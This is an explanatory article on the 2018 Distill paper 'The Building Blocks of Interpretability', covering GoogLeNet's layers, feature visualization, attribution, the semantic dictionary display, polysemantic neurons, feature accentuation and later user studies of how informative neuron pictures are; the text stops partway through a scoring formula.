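# The Building Blocks of Interpretability (2018): interfaces that combine feature visualization with attribution

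## The network, the two techniques and the aim of the 2018 article

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. A training procedure adjusts those weights using labelled examples. No engineer decides what each weight is for, so a network can classify well without anyone knowing how. Interpretability research tries to find out how these networks work.

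*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is an article by Chris Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan, Ian Johnson, Shan Carter, Ludwig Schubert, Katherine Ye and Alexander Mordvintsev. It appeared on March 6, 2018, in *Distill*, a peer-reviewed online journal of machine learning whose articles could contain interactive diagrams. Researchers already had feature visualization, which makes a picture of what some part of a network responds to, and attribution, which estimates how much each part contributed to an output. Olah and his co-authors combined the two in interactive displays, which they demonstrated on a single network, GoogLeNet.

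### GoogLeNet and the activation cube

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, which many later papers call InceptionV1. GoogLeNet won the classification task of that year's ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes, some as similar as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog. It had about a twelfth as many parameters as the network that had won two years earlier.

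The network is a stack of layers, 22 of them counting only those with weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels goes in at the bottom, and each layer computes new numbers from the numbers below it. Most of the stack consists of nine blocks, which the 2018 article labels mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on up to mixed5b. The article calls these blocks layers, and this usage is still common. Inside a block, filters of three sizes and a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, run side by side on the same input, and the block joins their results. Further pooling layers between some of the blocks halve the height and width. After mixed5b the network averages over all positions, which leaves 1,024 numbers, and a last layer turns these into 1,000 raw scores called logits, one for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

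Layer mixed4d, two thirds of the way up, makes a good running example. Its output for one image is a block of numbers 14 high, 14 wide and 528 deep. Height and width correspond to positions in the image, spaced 16 pixels apart. The depth is the number of channels, and a channel is one detector that the network applies at every position. Of the 528 channels, 112 come from the smallest filters, 288 from the middle size, 64 from the largest and 64 from the pooling branch. Each number in the block is an activation, and the calculation behind it is short:

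a[x, y, z] = max(0, b[z] + Σ w[z, i, j, c] · h[x+i, y+j, c])

Here h is the filter's input, i and j run over the filter's small window, and c runs over the input's channels. The weights w and the offset b depend on the channel z but not on the position (x, y), so each channel applies the same detector at 196 positions. The max(0, …) ensures that no activation is negative.

Olah and colleagues picture this block as a cube that can be cut in different ways. A single cell is a neuron, meaning one channel at one position, and mixed4d has 14 × 14 × 528 = 103,488 of them. Fixing the position and taking every channel gives an activation vector of 528 numbers, which is everything the layer computed at that position. Fixing the channel and taking every position gives a 14-by-14 map of where one detector responded. Writers in this field, including Olah and colleagues, often call a whole channel a "neuron".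 The choice of cut matters for the displays because a total for each position no longer shows which detectors contributed, while a total for each channel leaves out where in the image they responded.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made a picture of what each channel of GoogLeNet responds to, and *Feature Visualization — Appendix* collects the results layer by layer. Channels in mixed3a respond to simple textures. By mixed4a there are channels for dog eyes and rivets, and by mixed4c for wheels and palm trees. Layer mixed4d has channels for dog snouts, primates and snake heads, but some of its other channels respond to several unrelated things. In mixed5b, just below the logits, most of the pictures are collages that make little sense to a viewer. So a display built on such pictures has the best chance of working for layers in the middle of the network.

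Olah and colleagues used GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they said they did not know why. They released code for trying the displays on other networks, but GoogLeNet is a favourable case, and success on it may not carry over to them. Researchers have continued to study its middle layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) examined five of them, mixed4a to mixed4e, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that represent activations with a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. It reported that the branch with the largest filters specializes in each of the five layers.

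### What each technique shows and leaves out

Feature visualization uses optimization to make an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, channel or direction (a weighted combination of channels). Starting from random noise, a computer runs the image through the network and calculates whether slightly increasing each pixel would raise or lower the chosen channel's activation. It then changes all the pixels slightly to raise the activation and repeats the process, 2,560 times for most of the images that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published. Without further constraints, this produces a fine-grained, noisy pattern that activates the channel strongly but shows nothing recognizable. They therefore moved, rescaled and rotated the image by small random amounts at each step, and ran the optimization in a representation of the image where fine noise builds up less readily. One could instead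 search a collection of photographs for those that activate the channel most. But a photograph that activates a wheel detector usually also contains a car and a road, whereas optimization favors adding a road only if it raises the activation.

The same method can visualize a whole class by using its logit as the target. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that optimizing logits gave better images than optimizing probabilities. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to make one class probable is often to make all the others improbable, and the resulting image may not look much like the class.

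A feature visualization shows what pattern activates a channel, such as a snout for one channel of mixed4d, and is the same whatever photograph the network is processing. It doesn't show whether the channel responded to a particular photograph, or whether that response affected the label. In a Google blog post also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) wrote that the important thing missing from the 2017 work was how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

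Attribution estimates how much a part of the network or image contributed to an output. Its most familiar form is the saliency map, a heatmap over the image that marks the pixels with the most influence on a class. Attribution can also be applied deeper in the network, to estimate how much a position or channel in mixed4d added to the logit for "Labrador retriever". Olah and colleagues used a simple linear approximation, multiplying the activation by the rate at which the logit changes with it, and held that almost any other attribution method would work for their purposes. The result is a list of numbers, positive for parts that supported the class and negative for parts that counted against it.

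From such a list, an analyst may learn that channel 300 of mixed4d raised the Labrador logit more than any other channel, but still not know what channel 300 detects. Olah and Satyanarayan make the same complaint about raw activations, noting that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" is of little use even to an expert. Heatmaps over pixels are easier to read, but a bright patch on a dog's head doesn't show whether the model relied on the ear, the fur or the outline. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, adds that attribution to the input identifies what a model used but not how the model processed it.

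### What the article set out to do

The article's central idea is to use each technique to fill the gap left by the other. If attribution picks out channel 300 and feature visualization produces a picture of a floppy ear for that channel, a person can interpret the two together to mean that the floppy-ear detector responded and that its response raised the score for "Labrador retriever". Olah and Satyanarayan described this as being able to "stand in the middle of a neural network" and look at some of the decisions made there.

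The article built on demonstrations from 2015, in which Mordvintsev combined feature visualizations with activations. Olah generalized this work in early 2017 and added attribution, and Satyanarayan built most of the final interfaces. Olah and colleagues argued that machine learning researchers had developed powerful methods one at a time and neglected the interfaces through which people would use them, while researchers in human-computer interaction had designed rich interfaces without engaging deeply with those methods. Olah and colleagues wanted to treat the methods as parts that a designer could combine systematically, and they sketched a grammar for doing so.

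The article's running example is a photograph of a puppy and a kitten side by side. The photograph fits two of GoogLeNet's classes, "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat", so a useful display should separate the evidence for each class and show where in the picture it lies.

Olah and colleagues called their interfaces "speculative" and devoted a section to whether people should trust them. They raised two doubts: whether a neuron keeps roughly the same meaning from one image to the next, and whether any existing attribution method is reliable. Their answers drew on earlier research and on their own experience with the network. The article had three reviewers, and Justin Gilmer served as acting editor (Olah, Carter and Satyanarayan were all editors of *Distill*). But it included no experiment with users to measure whether people who had the displays knew more about GoogLeNet than people who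 did not. This is a real gap by the article's own standard, which was that a trustworthy interface should not lead users to wrong conclusions about the model, because finding out whether it does requires testing users.

### Four tests of understanding

"Understanding" a classifier can mean having any of several abilities, and a display might give a person one of them without the others. Four of these abilities are specific enough to test in an experiment.

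1. Predict how a neuron responds to a new image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give a small example from channel 143 of mixed4a. A single optimized picture had eyes and downward curves in it, which suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. When they forced the optimization to produce several different pictures, some had no eyes and one curved upward, so they revised the guess to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly agreed, and one of those that activated the channel showed a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. A stricter version would fix the prediction before anyone looks at the new images. An essay on the method, Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, explains why this matters: researchers adjust the procedure until the pictures look intelligible to them, so the pictures are good for forming a hypothesis about a neuron and cannot also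 confirm it.

2. Say what would change the output. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), a follow-up on the same network, has a memorable case: adding a picture of a baseball can switch GoogLeNet's label for an image from "grey whale" to "great white shark". A person who can name such a change in advance knows something about how the network decides. A complete list of what the channels detected would not be enough, since a channel can respond strongly to a texture in the background and have almost no effect on the label.

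3. Find an unknown fault. Olah and colleagues gave the detection of bias as one reason for wanting explanations at all, and they noted that discrimination can run so subtly through a model's behaviour that a person who judges only the outputs will miss it. The word "unknown" carries the weight here. Once someone knows that a classifier relies on the wrong cue, it is easy to find a picture that seems to show it. The fair trial is whether a person who has not heard of the fault finds it with the display, and finds it more often than a person without one.

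4. State a mechanism that survives intervention. An intervention changes part of a network or its input to see whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. OpenAI, in presenting a public collection of neuron pictures called Microscope, offered an example of the kind of claim at stake: channel 447 of mixed4c is a car detector, built from a wheel detector and a window detector in the layer below. The pictures may look like a car, a wheel and a window, and the claim could still be false, because the car channel might draw mainly on other inputs. But the claim has a consequence. If someone sets the wheel channel to zero, the car channel should respond less to photographs of cars, and if it responds as strongly as before, the proposed mechanism is wrong or at least incomplete.

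In practice, a person can have one of these abilities without another. Someone who tries enough altered images can learn what flips a label without understanding the mechanism, and someone who knows exactly how one channel works may never find the fault that matters. Intervention is the hardest of the four tests for an explanation to pass, but finding an unknown fault is probably more useful to a company about to release a classifier.

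## The semantic dictionary, which shows activations as pictures of neurons

The semantic dictionary is the simplest display in the 2018 article, and most of the others build on it. It shows each activation that GoogLeNet computes at one position of a photograph beside a feature visualization of the channel that produced it. The display works like a dictionary, with channel numbers as the words and pictures as the definitions. Ian Johnson and Chris Olah coined the name.

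### How the display works

Olah and colleagues released a working version as a notebook, a document of code that anyone can run in a browser. Most of the computing happens in advance. For each layer from mixed3a to mixed5a, they made a feature visualization of every channel and tiled the results into one large sheet, which took a few hours on a graphics processor. The sheet for mixed4d is 22 pictures wide, so its 528 channels fill 24 rows. The program can find any picture from its channel number. For example, channel 300 is in row 13 and column 14, counting from zero.

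The program needs to run the photograph through the network only once. At each of mixed4d's 196 positions, it keeps the four largest of the 528 activations, along with their channel numbers. It lays an invisible 14-by-14 grid over the photograph. When the user moves the cursor onto a square, the four pictures for that position appear, each with a grey bar whose height is proportional to the activation. All the bars use one scale, so the user can compare positions as well as channels. The display opens at the position with the largest single activation in the layer.

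Suppose the cursor is on the puppy's ear, where the largest activations are 600 for channel 300, 420 for channel 41 and 380 for channel 112 (the numbers are invented). The dictionary replaces the channel numbers with pictures of a drooping ear, a dog's snout and fur. The user can then conclude that GoogLeNet detected a floppy ear here and, less strongly, a snout and fur.

This procedure doesn't use the logits, so the display doesn't show whether the ear detector raised the score for "Labrador retriever". Because the pictures are made in advance, the display shows the same drooping ear for channel 300 in every photograph where that channel is among the most active.

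### Pictures or words

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues for showing neurons as pictures because words, though easier to print, lose information. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how long and droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them, but the phrase "floppy ear" would cover them all. Other patterns are familiar to the eye but have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network might also learn patterns that are alien to people, which words could not describe at all. Olah and colleagues considered images the natural symbols for an image classifier because the abstractions it learns are visual, and they would probably have used sound clips for a network that works on audio.

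GoogLeNet contains at least one good example to support this argument. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes "high-low frequency detectors", neurons in the early layers that respond when one side of their window contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. These seem to help the network find the edges of objects, especially in front of a blurred background. The researchers had not anticipated such a feature, and anyone labelling neurons from a ready-made list of objects and textures would have missed it. But the example also shows a limit of pictures, because the group already had a picture of every channel and these neurons still confused them at first. The detectors seemed simple to them only once they understood what the two sides of the window were for, which can easily be explained in a sentence.

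Words also have practical advantages. People can search and count them, and a second researcher can check the description "floppy ear" against new photographs, whereas two people may interpret the same picture differently. Later work on GoogLeNet again paired the pictures with words. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts the early neurons into named groups. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) automated the naming for networks that process both images and text. A second model received images marked to show where a neuron was active and wrote a description, such as "things related to lamps". *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) synthesizes one image that maximizes the summed activations of the neurons behind a prediction, then uses that image to produce a text explanation.

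The original worry about patterns without names remains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that networks may represent concepts that people have no words for, and that the search for them is underexplored. A system that always returns a phrase will also return one for neurons that represent such concepts, and the user may not be able to tell that it fits badly.

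### What the four pictures leave out

The article defines the dictionary as pairing every activation with a picture, but the notebook shows only four channels at each position because no one could read all 528 pictures. GoogLeNet's next layer, however, computes weighted sums over all the channels. If four channels have activations of 500 and a hundred others have activations of 50 (again invented figures), the visible four total 2,000 and the hidden hundred total 5,000. With roughly equal weights, the hidden channels would affect the next layer more. The display doesn't show this, but it could print the four channels' share of the total activation.

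Sorting by raw activation can also mislead, because the scale of a channel is partly arbitrary. Multiplying the incoming weights and offset of any channel in mixed4d by 10 makes its activation ten times as large, since max(0, 10u) = 10 · max(0, u). If the weights that later layers apply to that channel are then divided by 10, all later activations and all 1,000 logits stay the same, but the channel moves up the dictionary's list. In practice, a channel that activates strongly on most photographs can take one of the four places without being characteristic of this one. Dividing each activation by a typical value for that channel would correct for this. The list would then show what is unusual at a position, which may be closer to what a user wants to know.

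The highlighted square can also mislead, because a neuron in mixed4d draws on a much wider part of the photograph. Each layer of filters widens the area that can affect the neuron, so the thing that activated the ear detector may lie partly outside the square. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied the same problem in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and mix information among all of them. They found that the patch where a feature is most active often only accompanies the cause. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth, but it also depended on the eyes and nose, so "roaring face" described it better. Patches chosen by attribution restored or suppressed a feature more effectively than the most active patches did. GoogLeNet's middle layers mix information less freely, so the problem is probably milder there.

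### Neurons with more than one meaning

Even a complete list of activations, correctly scaled, would be useful only if the pictures were right. Olah and colleagues said so themselves: the dictionary assumes that a neuron has a fairly consistent meaning across images, and that feature visualization shows this meaning accurately. They had some evidence for both. They had made their pictures without any learned model of what natural images look like, so whatever appeared in a picture was there because it raised the activation. They had also looked at photographs that activated each neuron to different degrees, and generated several different pictures for some neurons. Many of GoogLeNet's neurons held up. (Whether people can use such pictures to predict a neuron's behaviour, and whether the pictures can be made to deceive, are questions that later experiments took up.)

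Other neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is channel 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to Olah and colleagues, these don't share some subtle visual property, since the feature visualizations contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car bodies as separate things. GoogLeNet isn't unusual in having such neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists several earlier and later papers that found vision neurons firing on unrelated concepts.

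*Zoom In* proposed that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which the network spreads one feature over many neurons so that it can store more features than it has neurons. Its evidence came from the car detector in mixed4c. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a comparable car detector. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them. Superposition remains the usual explanation, although some researchers now dispute it.

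The running example uses mixed4d, the layer right after mixed4c. A semantic dictionary for a photograph of a car could therefore give high ranks to several channels whose ready-made pictures show dogs. A user would reasonably conclude that GoogLeNet had wrongly detected a dog, when these channels were carrying the evidence for a car.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* sets a stricter standard for saying that a neuron represents one concept. The neuron should respond strongly to the concept and stay near zero otherwise, and changing its activation should push the output towards or away from that concept. A semantic dictionary gives evidence only about the first condition, and only for the photograph displayed.

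The 2018 article suggested two ways to handle polysemantic neurons. One was to show several pictures for each neuron. *Feature Visualization* describes how to make these pictures by optimizing them together, with a term in the objective that penalizes similarity between them.

C = −Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b)

Here Gₐ is a table for picture a with one entry for each pair of channels in a layer. Each entry is the product of the two activations, summed over all positions, so the table records which channels respond together regardless of where. Two pictures that excite the same combinations have a cosine near 1 and lower C. For channel 55 this method produced cats, foxes and cars. Its inventors noted that rewarding difference can add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, and doesn't divide the cases naturally. For a neuron in mixed5a that responds to balls, the method did not cleanly separate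 soccer balls and tennis balls into different pictures. It also gives the user more to look at, since four neurons with four pictures each make sixteen pictures, with nothing to mark the one that applies.

The other reply was to build the dictionary on directions other than single neurons. If a is the activation vector and v is a list of 528 weights, the entry for v has the size Σ v[z] · a[z] and a picture optimized for the same sum. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Nothing else in the display needs to change. The hard part is choosing the directions, and in 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert admitted they had almost no idea how to do it. In their experience, random directions often looked meaningful, but less often than single neurons did.

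Researchers have since found ways to learn better directions from data. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) amounts to a semantic dictionary of this kind. A user picks patches of an image, and the program returns similar examples for the learned features active there. *PURE* (2024) keeps the neurons but splits each polysemantic one into purer features according to the lower-level circuits that feed it. Its pictures are photographs, which it warns must be cropped to the part that activated the neuron.

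### Pictures that start from the photograph

Even with better directions, the dictionary would show each feature as a generic picture, which may not match what the feature is responding to in a given image. Channel 55 may respond to a cat's legs while the dictionary displays a cat's face or a car. A good ear detector may respond to a folded brown blanket, and a picture of an ear doesn't help the user see why.

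Hamblin, Fel and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Feature Accentuation* (2024). Their method starts the optimization from the photograph instead of from noise. It changes the photograph so that the chosen neuron or logit responds more strongly, while a penalty keeps it close to the original. In simplified notation, the program looks for the image x that maximizes

f(τ(x)) − λ · ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

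where x₀ is the photograph, f is the response to increase, h gives the activations of an early layer, and τ is a random crop with a little added noise. Each step averages over 16 such crops and applies the same crop to both images.

Setting the penalty takes the most work. If λ is too small, the photograph turns into something like an ordinary feature visualization, and if it is too large, nothing visible changes. Measuring distance in pixels produces faint patterns over the whole image, and measuring it in a late layer allows hallucinations, so Hamblin and colleagues chose early layers such as mixed3a. A suitable λ depends on the network and layer but hardly on the photograph, so a user has to find it only once for each network and layer.

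The results are most persuasive for the network's mistakes. When the network labelled a barber shop as a truck, the accentuated image turned the folds of a curtain into the side of a truck. In an archery scene labelled "chainsaw", the arrows' orange tips became a handle and their grey shafts became a blade. These explanations are hypotheses. One could test the first by smoothing the curtain and seeing whether the truck label disappears.

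The method can push a photograph towards any class, even one for which the network found no evidence. When Hamblin and colleagues accentuated a photograph of an iguana towards its most inhibited classes, one result had features of a school bus, and a viewer could wrongly infer that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. A photograph that already shows the feature perfectly would hardly change. The amount of change is therefore a poor guide to what the original photograph contained. To address this, they reveal the change only where an attribution map marks the original photograph as important. They scale the map against values for the same feature in many other photographs, hiding everything below one percentile and fully showing everything above another. The same scaling would help the semantic dictionary with channels whose activations are usually high.

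In the first of two tests of the method, Hamblin and colleagues compared activations layer by layer, using 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes. Ordinary feature visualizations of a class produced activations that correlated poorly with those of real photographs of the class. Accentuated images did much better, and on average their activations correlated more closely with those of the real photographs than the photographs' activations did with one another. This is reassuring about how the network processes accentuated images, but an image more typical of its class than real photographs are has also moved somewhat away from the particular photograph it is meant to explain. Hamblin and colleagues acknowledge that accentuation can use pathways that belong to other images.

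The second test roughly measures whether people can predict a neuron's response to a new image. For each of 50 randomly chosen channels in mixed4e, participants saw two image crops and chose the one that would activate the channel more. Both crops resembled a target crop that activated the channel strongly, but one produced zero activation. One group saw an accentuated version of the target, another saw the dataset photograph that activated the channel most, and a control group saw no explanation.

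| Explanation | Mean accuracy | Channels on which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 17 |
| Most activating photograph | 55.9% | 14 |
| Accentuated target | 58.4% | 22 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the accentuated images helped, but only a little. The paper reports a significant advantage (p = .021), but the lead over photographs was 2.5 points with standard errors of about five points, so it looks uncertain. Hamblin and colleagues also chose targets as unlike the most activating photograph as possible. That is fair, because the method is meant to explain atypical cases, but the lead may not extend to ordinary ones. No group saw a conventional feature visualization, so the experiment did not compare accentuation with the pictures that the semantic dictionary uses.

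In a follow-up, *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to neuroscience. They took two versions of a network that predicted the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex about equally well. They used each version to accentuate images to set levels, and showed these to the same monkey the next day. Images from the version trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to fool a network) controlled the neurons precisely. Images from the ordinary version, which mostly altered textures such as fur, had a far weaker effect. An accentuated image therefore shows what one network responds to, and another network that predicts the neurons equally well may respond to something else.

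Others have used generative models to make the changed images look more natural. *DiG-IN* (2023) steers the image generator Stable Diffusion towards pictures that strongly activate a neuron, and *CoLa-DCE* (2024) changes a photograph towards another class through a small number of chosen concepts, so that the viewer can tell which features changed. But as *Feature Visualization* had already pointed out, using a learned model of images makes it unclear which details came from the classifier and which from the generator. Hamblin and colleagues avoided generators for this reason. To explain why an image unexpectedly excites a neuron, *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) first finds the most similar existing image in the category that the neuron prefers, comparing only the features that drive that neuron.

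The most recent variant, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), edits the network's internal representation of the photograph instead of its pixels. It shifts the representation along the direction of one learned feature, and a separate decoder turns the result back into an image. The visible difference shows what the feature contributes to this photograph. The decoder is also a trained network, so the doubt about generators applies here too.

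## Tests of whether pictures of neurons are informative and faithful

The semantic dictionary works only if people draw the right conclusions from feature visualizations. In 2018, most of the evidence that they do came from the researchers who made the pictures. Since 2020, other groups have tested this, first by asking people to predict how a channel responds, and later by comparing how a network processes the pictures and photographs.

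All of these studies tested the pictures for a single channel or feature, not a complete interface. The semantic dictionary shows activations, so users don't have to predict them, but they do have to work out what each channel detects, and the display gives them only the picture to help with that. The results therefore apply directly to one component of the interfaces, but they don't show how well people interpret several pictures, activations and attributions together.

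### Choosing the photograph that activates a channel

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment on whether feature visualizations help people predict activations in the middle of a network. The experiment used GoogLeNet and visualizations made with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

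In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, with activation averaged over all positions. The participant had to choose the one that activated the channel more strongly. Except on control trials, the participant also saw reference images for the same channel, nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were either feature visualizations or photographs from ImageNet. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right.

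Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% of the time with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. On the trials they got right, they were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline, and the size of the gap surprised them.

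A second experiment, with 23 people, repeated the comparison and varied the number of reference images.

| Reference images for the channel | Feature visualizations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strong, second experiment | about 65% | 73% |

The last row is closest to the semantic dictionary, which shows one picture for each channel and no examples of what the channel doesn't respond to. Someone who knew the answer on only 30% of the trials and guessed on the rest would also score 65%.

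Borowski and colleagues also tested whether training helps people interpret the pictures, and whether random channels are harder to interpret than the ones researchers publish. People with experience of neural networks did no better than people without it (p = .44). Scores were slightly higher for channels that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had singled out as interpretable than for random ones, but not significantly. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate difference, but both groups did better with photographs than with synthesized pictures, on both sets of channels. The easiest channels seemed to be those whose reference images contained a clear shape or part of an object. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthesized pictures were, and a few called them exhausting.

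The experiment was easy by design because each choice was between photographs from opposite ends of the channel's range. The scores are therefore closer to an upper bound than to what people would achieve in ordinary use, where a semantic dictionary may display activations far below their channels' maximums.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the task. It repeated the experiment on two other networks but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 of 50,000. These contain little or no information about what the unit (a channel or neuron) detects, so people should have scored 50%, by chance. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They probably worked by elimination. If the weakly activating references are full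 of corn, a photograph of corn is probably the wrong answer, and people can work this out without knowing what the unit responds to.

The same shortcut may account for some of the 82% and the 92%. It probably doesn't explain why photographs did better, because they also did better when Borowski and colleagues showed only strongly activating references, which don't allow answering by elimination.

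### Causes and correlated content

Defenders of feature visualization can reasonably reply to this result that a synthesized picture should isolate what causes the activation, while a photograph also contains things that usually appear alongside the cause. This was a main reason Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used optimization.

The first task could not test the claim, because participants can choose correctly while misunderstanding what a channel detects. Suppose that all nine reference photographs for a wheel detector show cars on roads, and a participant wrongly concludes that the channel detects roads. The participant will still pick the right photograph when offered one of a car on a road and one of a bowl of fruit, because roads and wheels also appear together in the test photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that explanations are mainly supposed to cover natural images, so a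 test on natural images is fair. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict activations on ordinary photographs, but such a test does not show whether people know what caused the activation.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), many of the same researchers then designed a task that separates the two. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. They tried every possible position for the patch, then used the one that lowered the activation most in one copy and the one that left it highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

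This task comes closer to testing causal understanding because it asks about the effect of an intervention. Both copies come from the same photograph, so knowing that the channel responds to street scenes doesn't help. Suppose the channel responds to wheels, and one patch hides the wheel while the other hides the road. A person who thinks the channel detects roads will choose wrongly. To choose correctly for the right reason, a person has to know which part of the scene the channel depends on. The task still concerns only one channel's activation, so a person could do well on it without knowing whether the channel affects the label.

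The researchers recruited 323 people online, and 50 of them took part in each of five conditions. One group saw nine feature visualizations of the channel, another saw nine photographs, and a third saw a mixture of the two. A fourth group saw photographs with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most. The control group saw no reference images.

People chose correctly 68% of the time with feature visualizations (67% according to the body of the paper) and 60% of the time without any reference images. The groups given the other three kinds of reference image scored between 66% and 67%. People did better with each of the four kinds than with none, and the differences among the four were not significant.

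Even the advantage over the control group is small. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the utility of an explanation in a way that fits both experiments:

utility = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

For feature visualizations, this is about 32 percentage points in the first task and 8 in the second. People in the control group beat chance because the photograph contains clues. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible is correct 63% of the time, as is always choosing the copy whose patch covers the more uniform area. Someone who followed either rule and knew nothing about the channel would score only 5 points below the people who had seen its pictures.

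The 2021 study found no sign of the advantage that the defence predicts, but it is a limited test of the defence. The patch measured 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of the image, and was often too large to separate an eye from the snout next to it. Participants in the blurred condition did no better than anyone else, even though they saw exactly which region mattered in nine photographs, which is close to being told the answer. The two lead researchers, who knew the task thoroughly and worked through every condition, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. Perhaps many of the channels respond to things that no reference image makes clear, or perhaps the task is too coarse to detect the benefit of a better explanation. People did well on one channel that seemed to respond to yellow and black together, but were close to chance on many others.

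The experiment also can't separate what a picture contains from what people understand from it. A feature visualization might isolate the cause perfectly but look so strange that viewers don't recognize the same thing in a photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how often pairs of participants made the same choices, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was at most about 0.4, and people who had seen feature visualizations agreed relatively little. The researchers suspected that people use familiar images more consistently. Whether the information is missing or just hard to extract makes little practical difference for the 2018 interfaces, but it matters for anyone trying to improve the pictures.

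### Larger and newer networks

There were reasons to expect networks newer than GoogLeNet to have more readable neurons. A larger network has more neurons available to represent features separately, so superposition should be less of a problem. Networks trained on more images also make decisions more like those of people, which might mean they rely on features people recognize.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by asking people to choose between two photographs. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, with about 30 people judging each unit.

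None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on all of them, and most differences were not significant. People scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, than on GoogLeNet. Scores with feature visualizations seemed, if anything, to decline as the networks became better classifiers.

The study also extended the 2020 finding to other networks, where photographs were again more helpful than feature visualizations. One objection is that researchers had tuned the visualization method on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues partly addressed this by setting the number of optimization steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each network, but they could not revisit every design choice. They also included a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples,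 because such networks give cleaner visualizations. People scored substantially higher with its visualizations than with those of the ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still far more helpful.

When the researchers chose test photographs with less extreme activations, scores fell sharply. People who can tell the images that activate a channel most from those that activate it least may therefore know little about how it responds to most photographs, which produce activations between these extremes.

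Colin and colleagues later called the comparison between networks into question by finding that people can beat chance by elimination. They recalculated two of the 2023 scores, 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ViT-B/32 comes out ahead when each score is measured from that network's own baseline (60.0% and 53.6%, respectively). Small differences in the 2023 ranking are therefore weak evidence about which network is easier to interpret, though this one reversal doesn't show that larger networks are easier.

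Colin and colleagues replaced the task with two others that participants can't answer by elimination. In one, participants study a feature and then click where it should be active in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in a short sentence. The researchers used both tasks to test six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the networks, ViT-S and ViT-B, had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large image collections and then adapt to many purposes. CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone.

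Because many neurons are polysemantic, the study used features found by sparse autoencoders instead of individual neurons. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers took the three features that contributed most to each network's prediction, so that the material was comparable across networks.

They scored a click against a heatmap of where the feature was active. If p is the fraction of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m is the same fraction for a pixel of average value, the score is

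s = 0.5 · p / m if p < m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m) otherwise.

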